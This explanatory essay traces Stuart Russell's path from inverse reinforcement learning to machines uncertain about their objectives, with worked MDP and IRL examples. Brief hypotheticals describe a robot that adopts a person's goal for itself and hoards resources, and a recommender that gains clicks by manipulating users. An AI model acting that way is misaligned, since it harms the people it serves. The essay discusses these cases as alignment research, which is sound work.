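# Stuart Russell's path from inverse reinforcement learning to machines uncertain about their objectives

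## Rewards, policies and the assumption of a known objective

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward the agent is pursuing. From about 2014 he argued that engineers should build machines that serve human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. The unknown objective in inverse reinforcement learning belongs to somebody the machine observes, whereas in the later proposal it is the objective the machine itself has to serve. What connects the two ideas, and how much of the later one was already in the earlier work?

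Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. The book first appeared in 1995 and is the standard text of the field. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* in the Hindustan Times. Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

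Both ideas draw on the same small stock of terms from the mathematics of sequential choice. One household robot is enough to introduce them.

### A robot, a cup and a Markov decision process

Suppose the robot's only job is to carry a dirty cup from the living room, through the hall, to the kitchen. A **state** is a description of everything that matters to the decision at a given moment. The three states here are being in the living room with the cup, being in the hall with the cup, and having delivered the cup to the kitchen. In each of the first two states, the robot can take one of two **actions**: carry the cup onward or wait. Carrying works nine times in ten. Otherwise, a door sticks and the robot stays where it was.

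The **reward function** assigns each state and action a number for how good it is. This robot's designer awards 10 points when the cup reaches the kitchen and deducts 1 point for every attempt to move, to account for battery use and wear. Waiting earns nothing, and the robot can earn nothing more after delivery.

A model with these parts is a **Markov decision process**, or MDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so how the robot got to the hall doesn't affect what happens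 next.

A **policy** is a rule for what to do in each state. "Carry in both rooms" is one policy, and "wait in both rooms" is another. To compare policies, we need to add up rewards that arrive at different times, usually with a **discount factor**, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.9, then 10 points ten steps away are worth about 3.5 points now. Discounting keeps the total finite even when the agent runs forever. Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the process has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

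The **value** of a state under a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π. It satisfies

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being somewhere is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up.

Under the policy of always carrying, the expected immediate reward in the hall is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and there is a 0.1 chance of still being in the hall at the next step. So V(hall) = 8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V(hall), which gives 8.79. The same calculation for the living room gives 6.73. Waiting for ever is worth 0, so carrying is better.

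With only two rooms, we can find the best policy by inspection. For larger problems, Kaelbling and colleagues describe value iteration, which works backwards from the end. With one step left, the robot in the living room does best to wait, because moving loses a point and cannot get the cup to the kitchen in time. With two steps left, carrying is worth 5.48, with three 6.56, and with four 6.71, which is close to its final value. For an agent with no fixed end date and a discount factor below 1, there is a policy that is best from every starting state and does not change with time.

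If the designer deducts 6 points per move instead of 1, carrying the cup is still worthwhile in the hall (3.30 points). From the living room, carrying it all the way has a value of −3.66, so the best policy is to stand still and leave the cup where it is. The flat, the sticking door and the robot's motors are the same as before, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from the designer's numbers.

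### Beliefs, and what remains known in a POMDP

So far the robot has known its state exactly. Suppose instead that it considers the cup equally likely to be in the living room or the bedroom. A **belief** is a probability distribution over the possible states, in this case 0.5 for each room. The robot can point a camera through the living-room door, which detects the cup with probability 0.8 if it is there and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 if it is not.

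**Bayes' rule** revises a belief in the light of an observation. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. If the camera detects nothing, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the living room and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the bedroom. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives a new belief of 0.18 for the living room and 0.82 for the bedroom.

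To act on a belief, the robot needs **expected utility**, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the robot has time to search only one room, and finding the cup is worth 10 points. Its expected utility is 5 if it picks a room without looking, and 8.5 if it looks first and then searches the likelier room. Looking first is therefore worthwhile even with a 1-point penalty, although it does not move the cup.

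A **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. Kaelbling and colleagues add to the tuple a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The policy then maps beliefs, rather than states, to actions.

Their example is a row of four squares, with a goal on the third and the other three looking identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, except that the agent stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief in the first, second and fourth squares becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes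 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent never becomes certain, because any move might have failed. But if it has updated its belief correctly, no further detail of its past actions and observations would improve its choices.

POMDPs have no separate category of actions for gathering information. Asking for directions, for example, takes time and changes the agent's belief, and the agent weighs both effects together, as it does for any other action.

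All of this uncertainty is about the world, and the reward function R in the tuple is unchanged. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the planning problem as one that starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". The robot can be unsure how many points it is about to earn, because that depends on where the cup is. But it knows that a delivered cup earns 10 points, and camera readings give it no information about that rule. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the whole field in the same way, writing that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the current state and the effects of its actions, but still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective.

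### The fixed-objective model

In the fixed-objective model, which Russell calls the standard model, a designer fully specifies the objective before the machine runs. The machine treats that specification as correct and chooses the actions with the best expected results under it. Anything the designer left out has no weight in the machine's choices unless it affects something the designer included.

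In the preface to the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2021) acknowledge that earlier editions defined the aim of AI as building systems that try to maximise an expected utility provided by human designers. The fourth edition drops the assumption that the objective is known. Russell and Norvig also observe that the pattern is common well outside AI. The vocabulary varies by field, and some fields minimise a cost where others maximise a reward, but these differ only in sign.

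| Field | What the designer supplies | What the method returns | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A cost for each action and a test for the goal | The cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal | The shortest route to the kitchen, if doors never stick |
| Control theory | A cost function | A controller that minimises the cost | Motor commands that keep the cup level |
| Statistics | A loss function | A decision rule that minimises expected loss | A threshold for reporting "cup" from a camera image |
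| Operations research | Rewards | A policy that maximises their sum | A timetable for clearing several rooms |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward function and a discount factor | A policy, learned by trial, that maximises the expected discounted sum | The habit of carrying cups, acquired by earning points |

The statistical row is probably the least obvious, because nothing in it looks much like a goal. Suppose the designer decides that missing a cup is four times as bad as a false alarm. Then the best rule is to report a cup whenever its probability is above 0.2. If the designer had treated the two errors as equally bad, the threshold would have been 0.5. The designer determines the threshold by choosing the loss function, since the data cannot settle which threshold is right.

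Reinforcement learning also fits the pattern, even though the learner may start with no information about the reward function. Our robot might have to discover by trial that kitchens earn it points and moves lose it points. This is uncertainty about the world, much like not knowing which door sticks. The points define how well the robot is doing, and nothing it could observe would count as evidence that they measure the wrong thing. A reinforcement learner can therefore be ignorant of almost everything without having *objective uncertainty* in the sense that matters for Russell's later work, which is uncertainty about the objective the machine is meant to serve.

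The model also does not require the machine to succeed in optimising. Russell told Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, that for many problems the best possible answer would take billions of years to compute. Russell and Norvig therefore qualify the standard model to allow for limited rationality, in which the machine acts as well as it can in the time available. A robot with a mediocre policy still fits the fixed-objective model, provided that the designer's objective is the standard for judging that policy.

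The objective does not have to come from an engineer either. In *AI could be a disaster for humanity* (Piper, 2019), Russell gives the examples of a chess program, whose programmers give it the goal of winning, and a self-driving car, whose passenger enters the airport as the destination on the day of the trip. The car still receives its objective from outside, and that objective is then fixed for its planning.

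How much of AI fits this description depends partly on the period. In a talk that the Hindustan Times reported, Russell said the field tried to build rational behaviour from the late 1950s until about 2020, when it turned to systems that imitate what people write and say. The technical work that began in 1998 falls entirely within the earlier period, as do the first versions of Russell's criticism.

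Economics uses the same mathematics, but nobody gives a shopper a utility function, and this difference bears directly on the 1998 problem. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified speaking of one by starting from conditions that any sensible set of preferences should meet, such as transitivity. In the example Russell gave Carroll, someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage violates transitivity, and would pay for three swaps only to end up with the original pizza. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all the conditions behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility, even if it never does the calculation. When a finger comes towards your eye, for example, you blink, which is what the calculation would have recommended, but your brain did not perform it. A utility function can therefore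 describe behaviour that no designer specified, and an observer who sees only the behaviour can try to work out the function.

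## Inferring a reward from behaviour, 1998 to 2000

Economists had been estimating such functions for two decades when Russell brought the problem to machine learning in July 1998. He presented it at the Annual Conference on Computational Learning Theory in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), repeat Russell's definition of inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. An observer has to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The sensory measurements matter because an agent can act only on what it perceives, so a fox that walks past a hidden rabbit may still like rabbit. The observer also needs the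 model because a fox that climbs a hill may like hills, or may be heading for the only stream, at the top.

### What the 1998 abstract was about

More than half of the works Russell cites in 1998 are about agents that must learn while seeing only part of their environment, not about inferring rewards. They include Åström's 1965 paper on control with incomplete state information, several papers on probabilistic networks that track a changing world, and work by Parr and Russell on reinforcement learning with hierarchies, in which a designer constrains the learner with partly specified programs.

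Russell had also addressed this subject in *Uncertain Learning Agents (Abstract)* (1997), written for the European Conference on Machine Learning. He complained that AI had only recently begun to take partial observability seriously, and described tools for learning models of a partially observable environment, for keeping track of what is happening in it, and for reinforcement learning with hierarchical descriptions of behaviour. The agents in the title are uncertain about the world, like the robot that doesn't know which room the cup is in.

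The other references from 1998 suggest why someone would want to infer a reward from behaviour. Several are about bees foraging, birds learning to sing, and horses changing gait. Hoyt and Taylor had studied the energy horses use at each gait in 1981, and in 1991 Farley and Taylor proposed a mechanical trigger for the change from trot to gallop. These suggest different reward functions. A horse that minimises energy should start to gallop at the speed where galloping begins to use less energy than trotting, whereas a horse that avoids strain should start when the forces of trotting become too large. A biologist can't observe the horse's reward function directly, so they have to infer it from the horse's behaviour to find out which explanation is right.

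Economists have the same difficulty with people. Russell cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on estimating how firms' demand for labour changes over time. He also cites a paper in which John Rust asks whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle behind value iteration. Rust's question is awkward for IRL, because inferring what an agent is optimising requires assuming that it is optimising something.

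Control theory had posed the inverse problem even earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer who sees optimal control decisions can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function behind them, a problem called inverse optimal control. For example, an engineer who watches an autopilot sharply correct a plane's course when it drifts might want to know how heavily the designer penalised drift relative to fuel. Kalman had already seen that an observer can conclude only that the observed decisions are best under the cost function, and perhaps not uniquely best. Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 abstract with observing that IRL is likewise ill-posed, meaning that the evidence does not determine a single answer.

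### The condition a reward must satisfy

Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell worked out exactly how ill-posed the problem is. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave two reasons for wanting a solution. One was Russell's interest in the rewards that natural systems optimise. The other was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture on the paper, Parr (2024) motivates the second reason by asking what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Most people can demonstrate the skill far more easily than they can write down its reward function.

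A two-room example illustrates the mathematics. A cat lives in a flat with room A to the west and room B to the east. At each step it can walk east and end up in B, or walk west and end up in A, whichever room it started in. The cat always walks east, so it goes to B and stays there. The problem is to find the rewards that would make this the best policy.

Ng and Russell assume that the reward depends only on the state, so R is a column of two numbers, R(A) and R(B). They describe each action a by a matrix P_a, with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might reach. Each entry is the probability of that move. P_a* is the matrix for the action we observe the agent take. If it takes different actions in different states, we can relabel them so that a* always stands for the observed one. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged,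 and γ is the discount factor.

The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides, starts from the equation for the value of a policy. In matrix form it is

V = R + γ P_a* V.

Collecting the terms in V gives (I − γP_a*) V = R, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a*)^(-1) R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent starts in s. Multiplying the inverse by R adds up the rewards for those visits.

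A policy is optimal exactly when no other action, taken once before returning to the policy, would do better from any state. So for every other action a,

R + γ P_a* V ≥ R + γ P_a V,

where the inequality has to hold in every row. R appears on both sides and drops out, which is where the assumption that rewards depend only on the state earns its keep. Dividing by γ and substituting for V leaves

(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)^(-1) R ≥ 0.

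In words, the observed action must always lead to states at least as valuable as any alternative would, with values calculated from R itself. If the inequality is strict everywhere, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

For the cat, let γ be 0.9. Staying in B for ever is worth 10 R(B), and starting in A is worth R(A) + 9 R(B). Walking east leads to B and walking west leads to A, so the condition requires

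10 R(B) − [R(A) + 9 R(B)] = R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0.

Every reward function with R(B) at least as large as R(A) therefore fits. The cat might get 1 point in B and none in A, gain 100 in B and lose 5 in A, or lose 2 in B and 3 in A. It might also get nothing anywhere, which would make every action optimal, including walking east. An observer who assumes that the cat never makes a mistake cannot rule out any of these, however many times they watch it walk east.

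The cup-carrying robot has the same problem on a slightly larger scale. Its designer deducted 1 point for each move, but it would have carried the cup from both rooms at any penalty up to about 4.2 points. An observer who knows that a delivery earns 10 points can watch the robot carry cups all day and conclude that the penalty per move is at most about 4.2. Without knowing the delivery reward, the observer can only infer a limit on the ratio of the penalty to the reward.

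Ng and Russell call **reward ambiguity** "degeneracy". The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes it as a key issue for all three of the paper's algorithms.

### Picking one answer

Ng and Russell responded by adding their own preferences about which reward to choose. The optimality condition consists of linear inequalities, so a computer can search the rewards that satisfy it by **linear programming**, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear limits. They still had to choose the quantity to maximise.

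Ng and Russell's main heuristic chooses the reward function that maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap between the value of the observed action and that of the next best action. A reward of zero everywhere makes every gap zero, so the heuristic usually rules it out. Rewards also need an upper limit on their size, since otherwise scaling them up would widen the gaps without limit. A further term subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Raising λ favours reward functions that are nonzero in only a few states, on the assumption that simple explanations are better.

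For the cat, suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The gap is R(B) − R(A) in each of the two rooms (leaving out a constant factor of γ), so the program maximises

2[R(B) − R(A)] − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

If λ is above 2, the program assigns a reward of zero to both A and B. If λ is below 2, it assigns 1 to B and −1 to A, because a negative reward for A widens the gap. That answer implies that the cat dislikes A as much as it likes B, though its behaviour is no evidence for or against the dislike. The program never returns what might seem the most natural reading, that the cat likes B and doesn't mind A.

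When there are infinitely many states, it is no longer possible to list a reward for each. Ng and Russell's second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

where each φ measures something about the state, such as a car's speed, and the weights α are what the algorithm has to find. It checks the optimality condition at a finite sample of states. The true reward may not be any weighted sum of the chosen features, so the algorithm penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them.

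Both of these algorithms require the agent's complete policy. An observer usually has only some recorded runs, or trajectories, and the third algorithm handles that case. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the algorithm starts with a random policy and estimates how much reward that policy and the expert would each collect for any given weights. It chooses the weights that favour the expert most, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of competing policies, and chooses the weights again. Each round produces a stronger competing policy, so the weights have to capture more of what distinguishes the expert.

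Ng and Russell tried the methods on three small problems. The first was a five-by-five grid in which only one corner square carried a reward and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. With no simplicity penalty, the linear program recovered a rough version of the reward, with small spurious values on other squares. A larger penalty removed most of these and left something close to the original. The second was the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point for every step. From the optimal policy, the algorithm recovered a reward that was nearly flat until the goal, like the true reward. The third was a continuous version of the grid, in which the algorithm had only sampled trajectories to work from. The best policy for the inferred reward chose a different action from the true optimal policy in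 roughly 3% to 10% of cases, but Ng and Russell found no significant difference in how much true reward the two policies collected.

The continuous grid result seems to me the most informative of these because it separates finding the right reward from finding one that is good enough to act on.

The grid world was an easy test. The true reward was zero on all but one square, which is the kind of reward the simplicity penalty favours, and the expert was optimal by construction. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal experts as an important problem for later work.

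Choosing one reward remains difficult in later work. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) again addresses the problem that a zero reward is feasible but useless. It uses a method similar to the margin, choosing the reward under which the expert outperforms a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random, by as much as possible.

### Keeping more than one answer

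Ramachandran and Amir thought it was a mistake to insist on a single reward when the evidence supports many. They treated the expert's actions as evidence and used Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for every candidate reward function. This requires a prior, meaning the probabilities before any observation, and a model of how likely the expert is to take each action if a given reward is the true one. Their model is

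Pr(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R)),

where Q*(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The expert picks better actions more often but sometimes errs. The number α expresses confidence in the expert: at α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows the mistakes disappear. The model also assumes that the expert is simply pursuing the reward, so an expert who slowed down or exaggerated a movement for a pupil's benefit would mislead it.

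In the cat example with α = 1, the observer initially considers three candidate rewards equally likely. If the cat gets 1 point in B and none in A, walking east is worth 0.9 more than walking west, and the cat walks east with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or 0.71. If it gets nothing anywhere, the probability is 0.5. If the reward is in A, it is 0.29. After two eastward steps, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the square of the relevant probability, giving products in the ratio 0.505 : 0.25 : 0.084. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 60% for a reward in B, 30% for no reward and 10% for a reward in A.

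| Candidate reward | Chance of walking east | Before watching | After 2 steps east | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in B, 0 in A | 0.71 | 33% | 60% | 79% | 97% |
| 0 in both | 0.50 | 33% | 30% | 19% | 3% |
| 0 in B, 1 in A | 0.29 | 33% | 10% | 2% | under 1% |

Allowing for mistakes makes the evidence more informative. The zero reward passed Ng and Russell's test, but it now becomes less likely with each step east, because an indifferent cat probably wouldn't walk east ten times in a row.

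It has not removed the ambiguity, though. A fourth candidate, with 6 points in B and 5 in A, would predict exactly the same behaviour as the first, because only the difference between the rooms affects the cat's choices. The ratio between the two candidates' probabilities will therefore stay the same as in the prior, however long the observer watches.

Ramachandran and Amir also showed that, if the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero. The algorithm's simplicity penalty acts as a prior belief that most states carry little reward. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean to the most probable reward, which they thought a poor summary because the distribution over rewards often has several peaks.

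The experiments used randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and two simulated, imperfect experts. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it had found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to the true rewards, and its policies lost less value. Some of that advantage comes from the design of the test, since the experts made mistakes and only the Bayesian method allowed for them. But real experts make mistakes too, so it is fair to test how well the methods handle them.

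**Maximum-entropy IRL** (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008) also replaces perfect choice with probabilities, but it assigns them to the paths an agent might take and still returns one set of reward weights. The model must reproduce the average totals of features in the demonstrated paths, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions over paths would do so. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what the totals require. In a world without chance events, the probability of a path is then proportional to e to the power of its total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

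The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's model assigns them to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two separate at a second. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. An action-by-action model divides the probability equally at each junction, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. Drivers' apparent preferences would then depend partly on where the junctions are.

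Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held out of the training data, given only the start and the destination.

| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
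|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the action-by-action model is small but statistically significant. However, these figures measure how well the method predicts drivers, and nobody had the drivers' true reward functions to compare with the inferred ones. A reward can predict taxi routes in Pittsburgh very well and still be wrong about why the drivers take them. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), a refinement called maximum causal entropy IRL had become the most popular formulation by 2022.

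### What more evidence can settle

Would the ambiguity go away with enough data? Cao and colleagues answered this for agents that choose noisily in much the way described above. They gave the observer everything short of the reward itself: the exact probability of every action, the exact workings of the environment, the discount factor and the amount of noise. Then they proved that the observer can pick any numbers at all for the values of the states, v(s), and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour. With α for the agent's reliability, as before, it is

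R(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) + v(s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. There is one free number for each state, so a problem with a thousand states leaves a thousand numbers undetermined. Any two rewards that fit differ by a term of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell had studied in 1999 under the name of reward shaping.

Suppose the cat walks east with probability 0.71 from both rooms. Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward of −0.34 for walking east and −1.24 for walking west, in either room, which describes a cat that likes walking east and doesn't care where it ends up. Setting v(A) to 9 and v(B) to 10 gives a reward of −0.34 for any action in A and 0.66 for any action in B, which describes a cat that likes being in room B and doesn't care how it gets there. Both cats behave identically in this flat.

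If both cats move to a mirror-image flat, with B to the west, the first still walks east and mostly ends up in A, while the second turns round and heads for B. Cao and colleagues proved that this method works quite generally. If an observer sees behaviour under the same reward in two environments that differ enough, or under two different discount factors, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which affects no choice. This is a precise reason for Russell to have defined the problem in terms of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances". The result assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. When they are estimated from real data, small errors can become large ones if the two environments are too alike.

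Cao and colleagues explain why economists care about the difference between the two cats. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their decisions when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Economists need to know the rewards that people actually face to predict those effects.

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes and serious for others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, built a general method on this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They worked out which changes to a reward function are undetectable from expert demonstrations, and which from comparisons between trajectories, even with infinite data. They then asked which changes affect the task the reward will be used for. If none of the undetectable changes do, the observer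 has learned enough. Adding 5 points to both rooms, for example, is undetectable but makes no difference to anyone planning a route. Replacing a liking for B with a liking for walking east is harmless in the original flat but matters a great deal in the mirror-image one.

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without some assumption about how the two are related. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when the observer has to infer that relation as well. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which converts the reward into behaviour, well or badly, and assumed that the observer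 sees only the behaviour.

A third cat wants to be in A but plans perversely, favouring worse actions exactly as strongly as an ordinary cat favours better ones. In the formula, this changes α from 1 to −1. The cat walks east with probability 0.71, just like the cat that wants to be in B. Moving to the mirror-image flat doesn't tell them apart, because both cats walk west there with probability 0.71. Changing the discount factor doesn't help either, because the methods that separated the first two cats depended on knowing α.

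Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to rule out the perverse cat. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program for the perverse cat is the program for the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer. Another degenerate explanation, that the agent does whatever it does and has no preferences at all, is about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account of a human being, with particular desires and biases, is likely to be longer than these, so a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong answer.

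People can work out what other people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result is compatible with that. When someone swears after losing a game of chess, we conclude that they wanted to win and played badly, not that they wanted to lose and played well. But we rely on a good deal of knowledge about people that the moves don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an inference method needs some such assumptions from outside the behaviour, and that neither more behaviour nor a general preference for simplicity can replace them.

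Researchers are still working to narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines evidence from several imperfect demonstrators, and the set of feasible rewards shrinks as more demonstrators are added. Its experiments range from a grid world, much as in 2000, to fine-tuning language models.

### The observer's uncertainty

A biologist who is 60% sure that the cat prefers room B is uncertain about the cat's preferences but not about their own aims, such as publishing a correct paper about cats. Finding out that the cat prefers room A would not change those aims.

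Apprenticeship learning comes closer to Russell's later proposal, because the machine acts on the reward it infers. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, to minimise its average loss, the machine should calculate the mean of the candidate rewards and follow the best policy for that mean. This works because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its expected value over many candidate rewards equals its value under their average. After the cat takes two steps east, the mean reward is 0.60 for B and 0.10 for A, so the machine goes to B.

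From then on, the apprentice plans as the cup-carrying robot did with its designer's numbers. It started with a distribution over rewards but replaced this with a single reward function before taking its first step. The expert does nothing in the model after the demonstrations, so the apprentice cannot ask the expert anything and has no reason to wait.

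## From an unknown human reward to a machine unsure of its own objective

A household robot watches its owner, Alice, make coffee every morning for a month and infers that coffee is worth 10 points to her. If the robot adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives as its first objection to relying on IRL alone to give machines their aims that a robot could learn to pursue a person's reward for itself. Alice's behaviour fits a reward function that awards 10 points when *Alice* has coffee. It fits equally well a function that awards 10 points when *I* have coffee, where "I" is whoever is choosing, because Alice both chose and drank the coffee every morning the robot watched. The two functions lead to different actions once the robot does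 the choosing. If the jar holds enough for one cup, a robot with the first function makes it for Alice, and a robot with the second keeps it.

A robot has no use for coffee, but it could use money, electricity or influence, and people want plenty of those. Russell has since called goals of this kind indexical, a linguistic term for words such as "I" and "here" that refer to different things depending on who says them. In 2022 he suggested that people form their preferences partly by something like IRL, absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behavior of those around them. Nobody minds if a child who watches her parents drink coffee grows up to want it too, but a robot that developed in the same way would compete with Alice for coffee.

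The 2016 solution gave the robot one fixed aim, to maximise Alice's reward, and left it to find out what that reward is. Watching her then helps the robot pursue its aim without changing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw easy to fix, and mathematically it is, since the human's reward replaces the robot's own. But the change gives the uncertainty left over from IRL a new role, because a robot that is unsure what Alice wants, unlike the biologist watching the cat, doesn't fully know what would count as doing its own job well.

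### Three claims that are easy to run together

Under the proposal, the machine serves human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and uses human behaviour as its evidence about them. A machine can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

If its designer wrote down the household's preferences perfectly, the cup-carrying robot would serve them with no uncertainty. An algorithm that chooses posts for social media is uncertain about its users and learns from their behaviour, but only to get more clicks. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing its users than by pleasing them, because people with more extreme politics are more predictable, which makes it easier to find items they will click on. A robot that aimed to serve Alice and was unsure what she likes, but had no way to learn more about her, would behave exactly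 as if it had no uncertainty.

Russell set out three principles in *Human Compatible*, which Quanta Magazine quoted in a 2020 profile of him. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how humans behave.

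Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, from 1942, included a separate rule that robots must protect themselves. Russell needs no such rule, because a broken robot can't help anyone. He also addresses his principles to designers. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that they are "not laws for robots to follow" but guarantees that the software benefits its user.

Russell uses "behaviour" and "preferences" broadly. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests such as "tea, please", permissions, failures to act, and the objects and institutions that people have made. A person's preferences are how they would rank gambles over complete futures, which include everything that might happen from now on, so nobody could write out their own in full.

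Uncertainty is the only one of the principles that will be true of any real machine whether or not its designer intends it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that machines will inevitably be uncertain about our objectives, since the objectives are in us and we are uncertain about them ourselves. He calls this "a feature, not a bug" because he thinks it will lead machines to defer to people. A designer can decide whether the machine keeps track of the uncertainty or replaces it with a single best estimate, as the apprentice in Ramachandran and Amir's method does. Keeping track of it is a waste of effort in one important case.

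### When the average is enough

Ramachandran and Amir's rule for the apprentice, to follow the best policy for the mean reward, holds for any robot that will get no further evidence about the true reward R. The proof takes two lines. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. Then the expected value of the policy is

E[V(π)] = E[Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)]

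= Σ d(s, a) E[R(s, a)].

The first line adds up the rewards the robot collects. The second moves the average inside the sum, which is valid because d(s, a) is the same whichever R is true. The result is the value of π under the mean reward, so the uncertainty doesn't change what the robot does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for the stage of their game at which the robot can learn nothing more from the human. Russell makes the same point in his 2022 essay, where he also calls uncertainty about objectives surprisingly understudied. The point may partly explain the neglect, though he doesn't say so. In the games and puzzles that AI researchers often studied, the rules supply the objective. When the objective was uncertain, a researcher could average over the possibilities and lose nothing, as long as no more evidence was coming. Russell gives recommending medical treatment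 as an exception, because the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers are not known at the outset.

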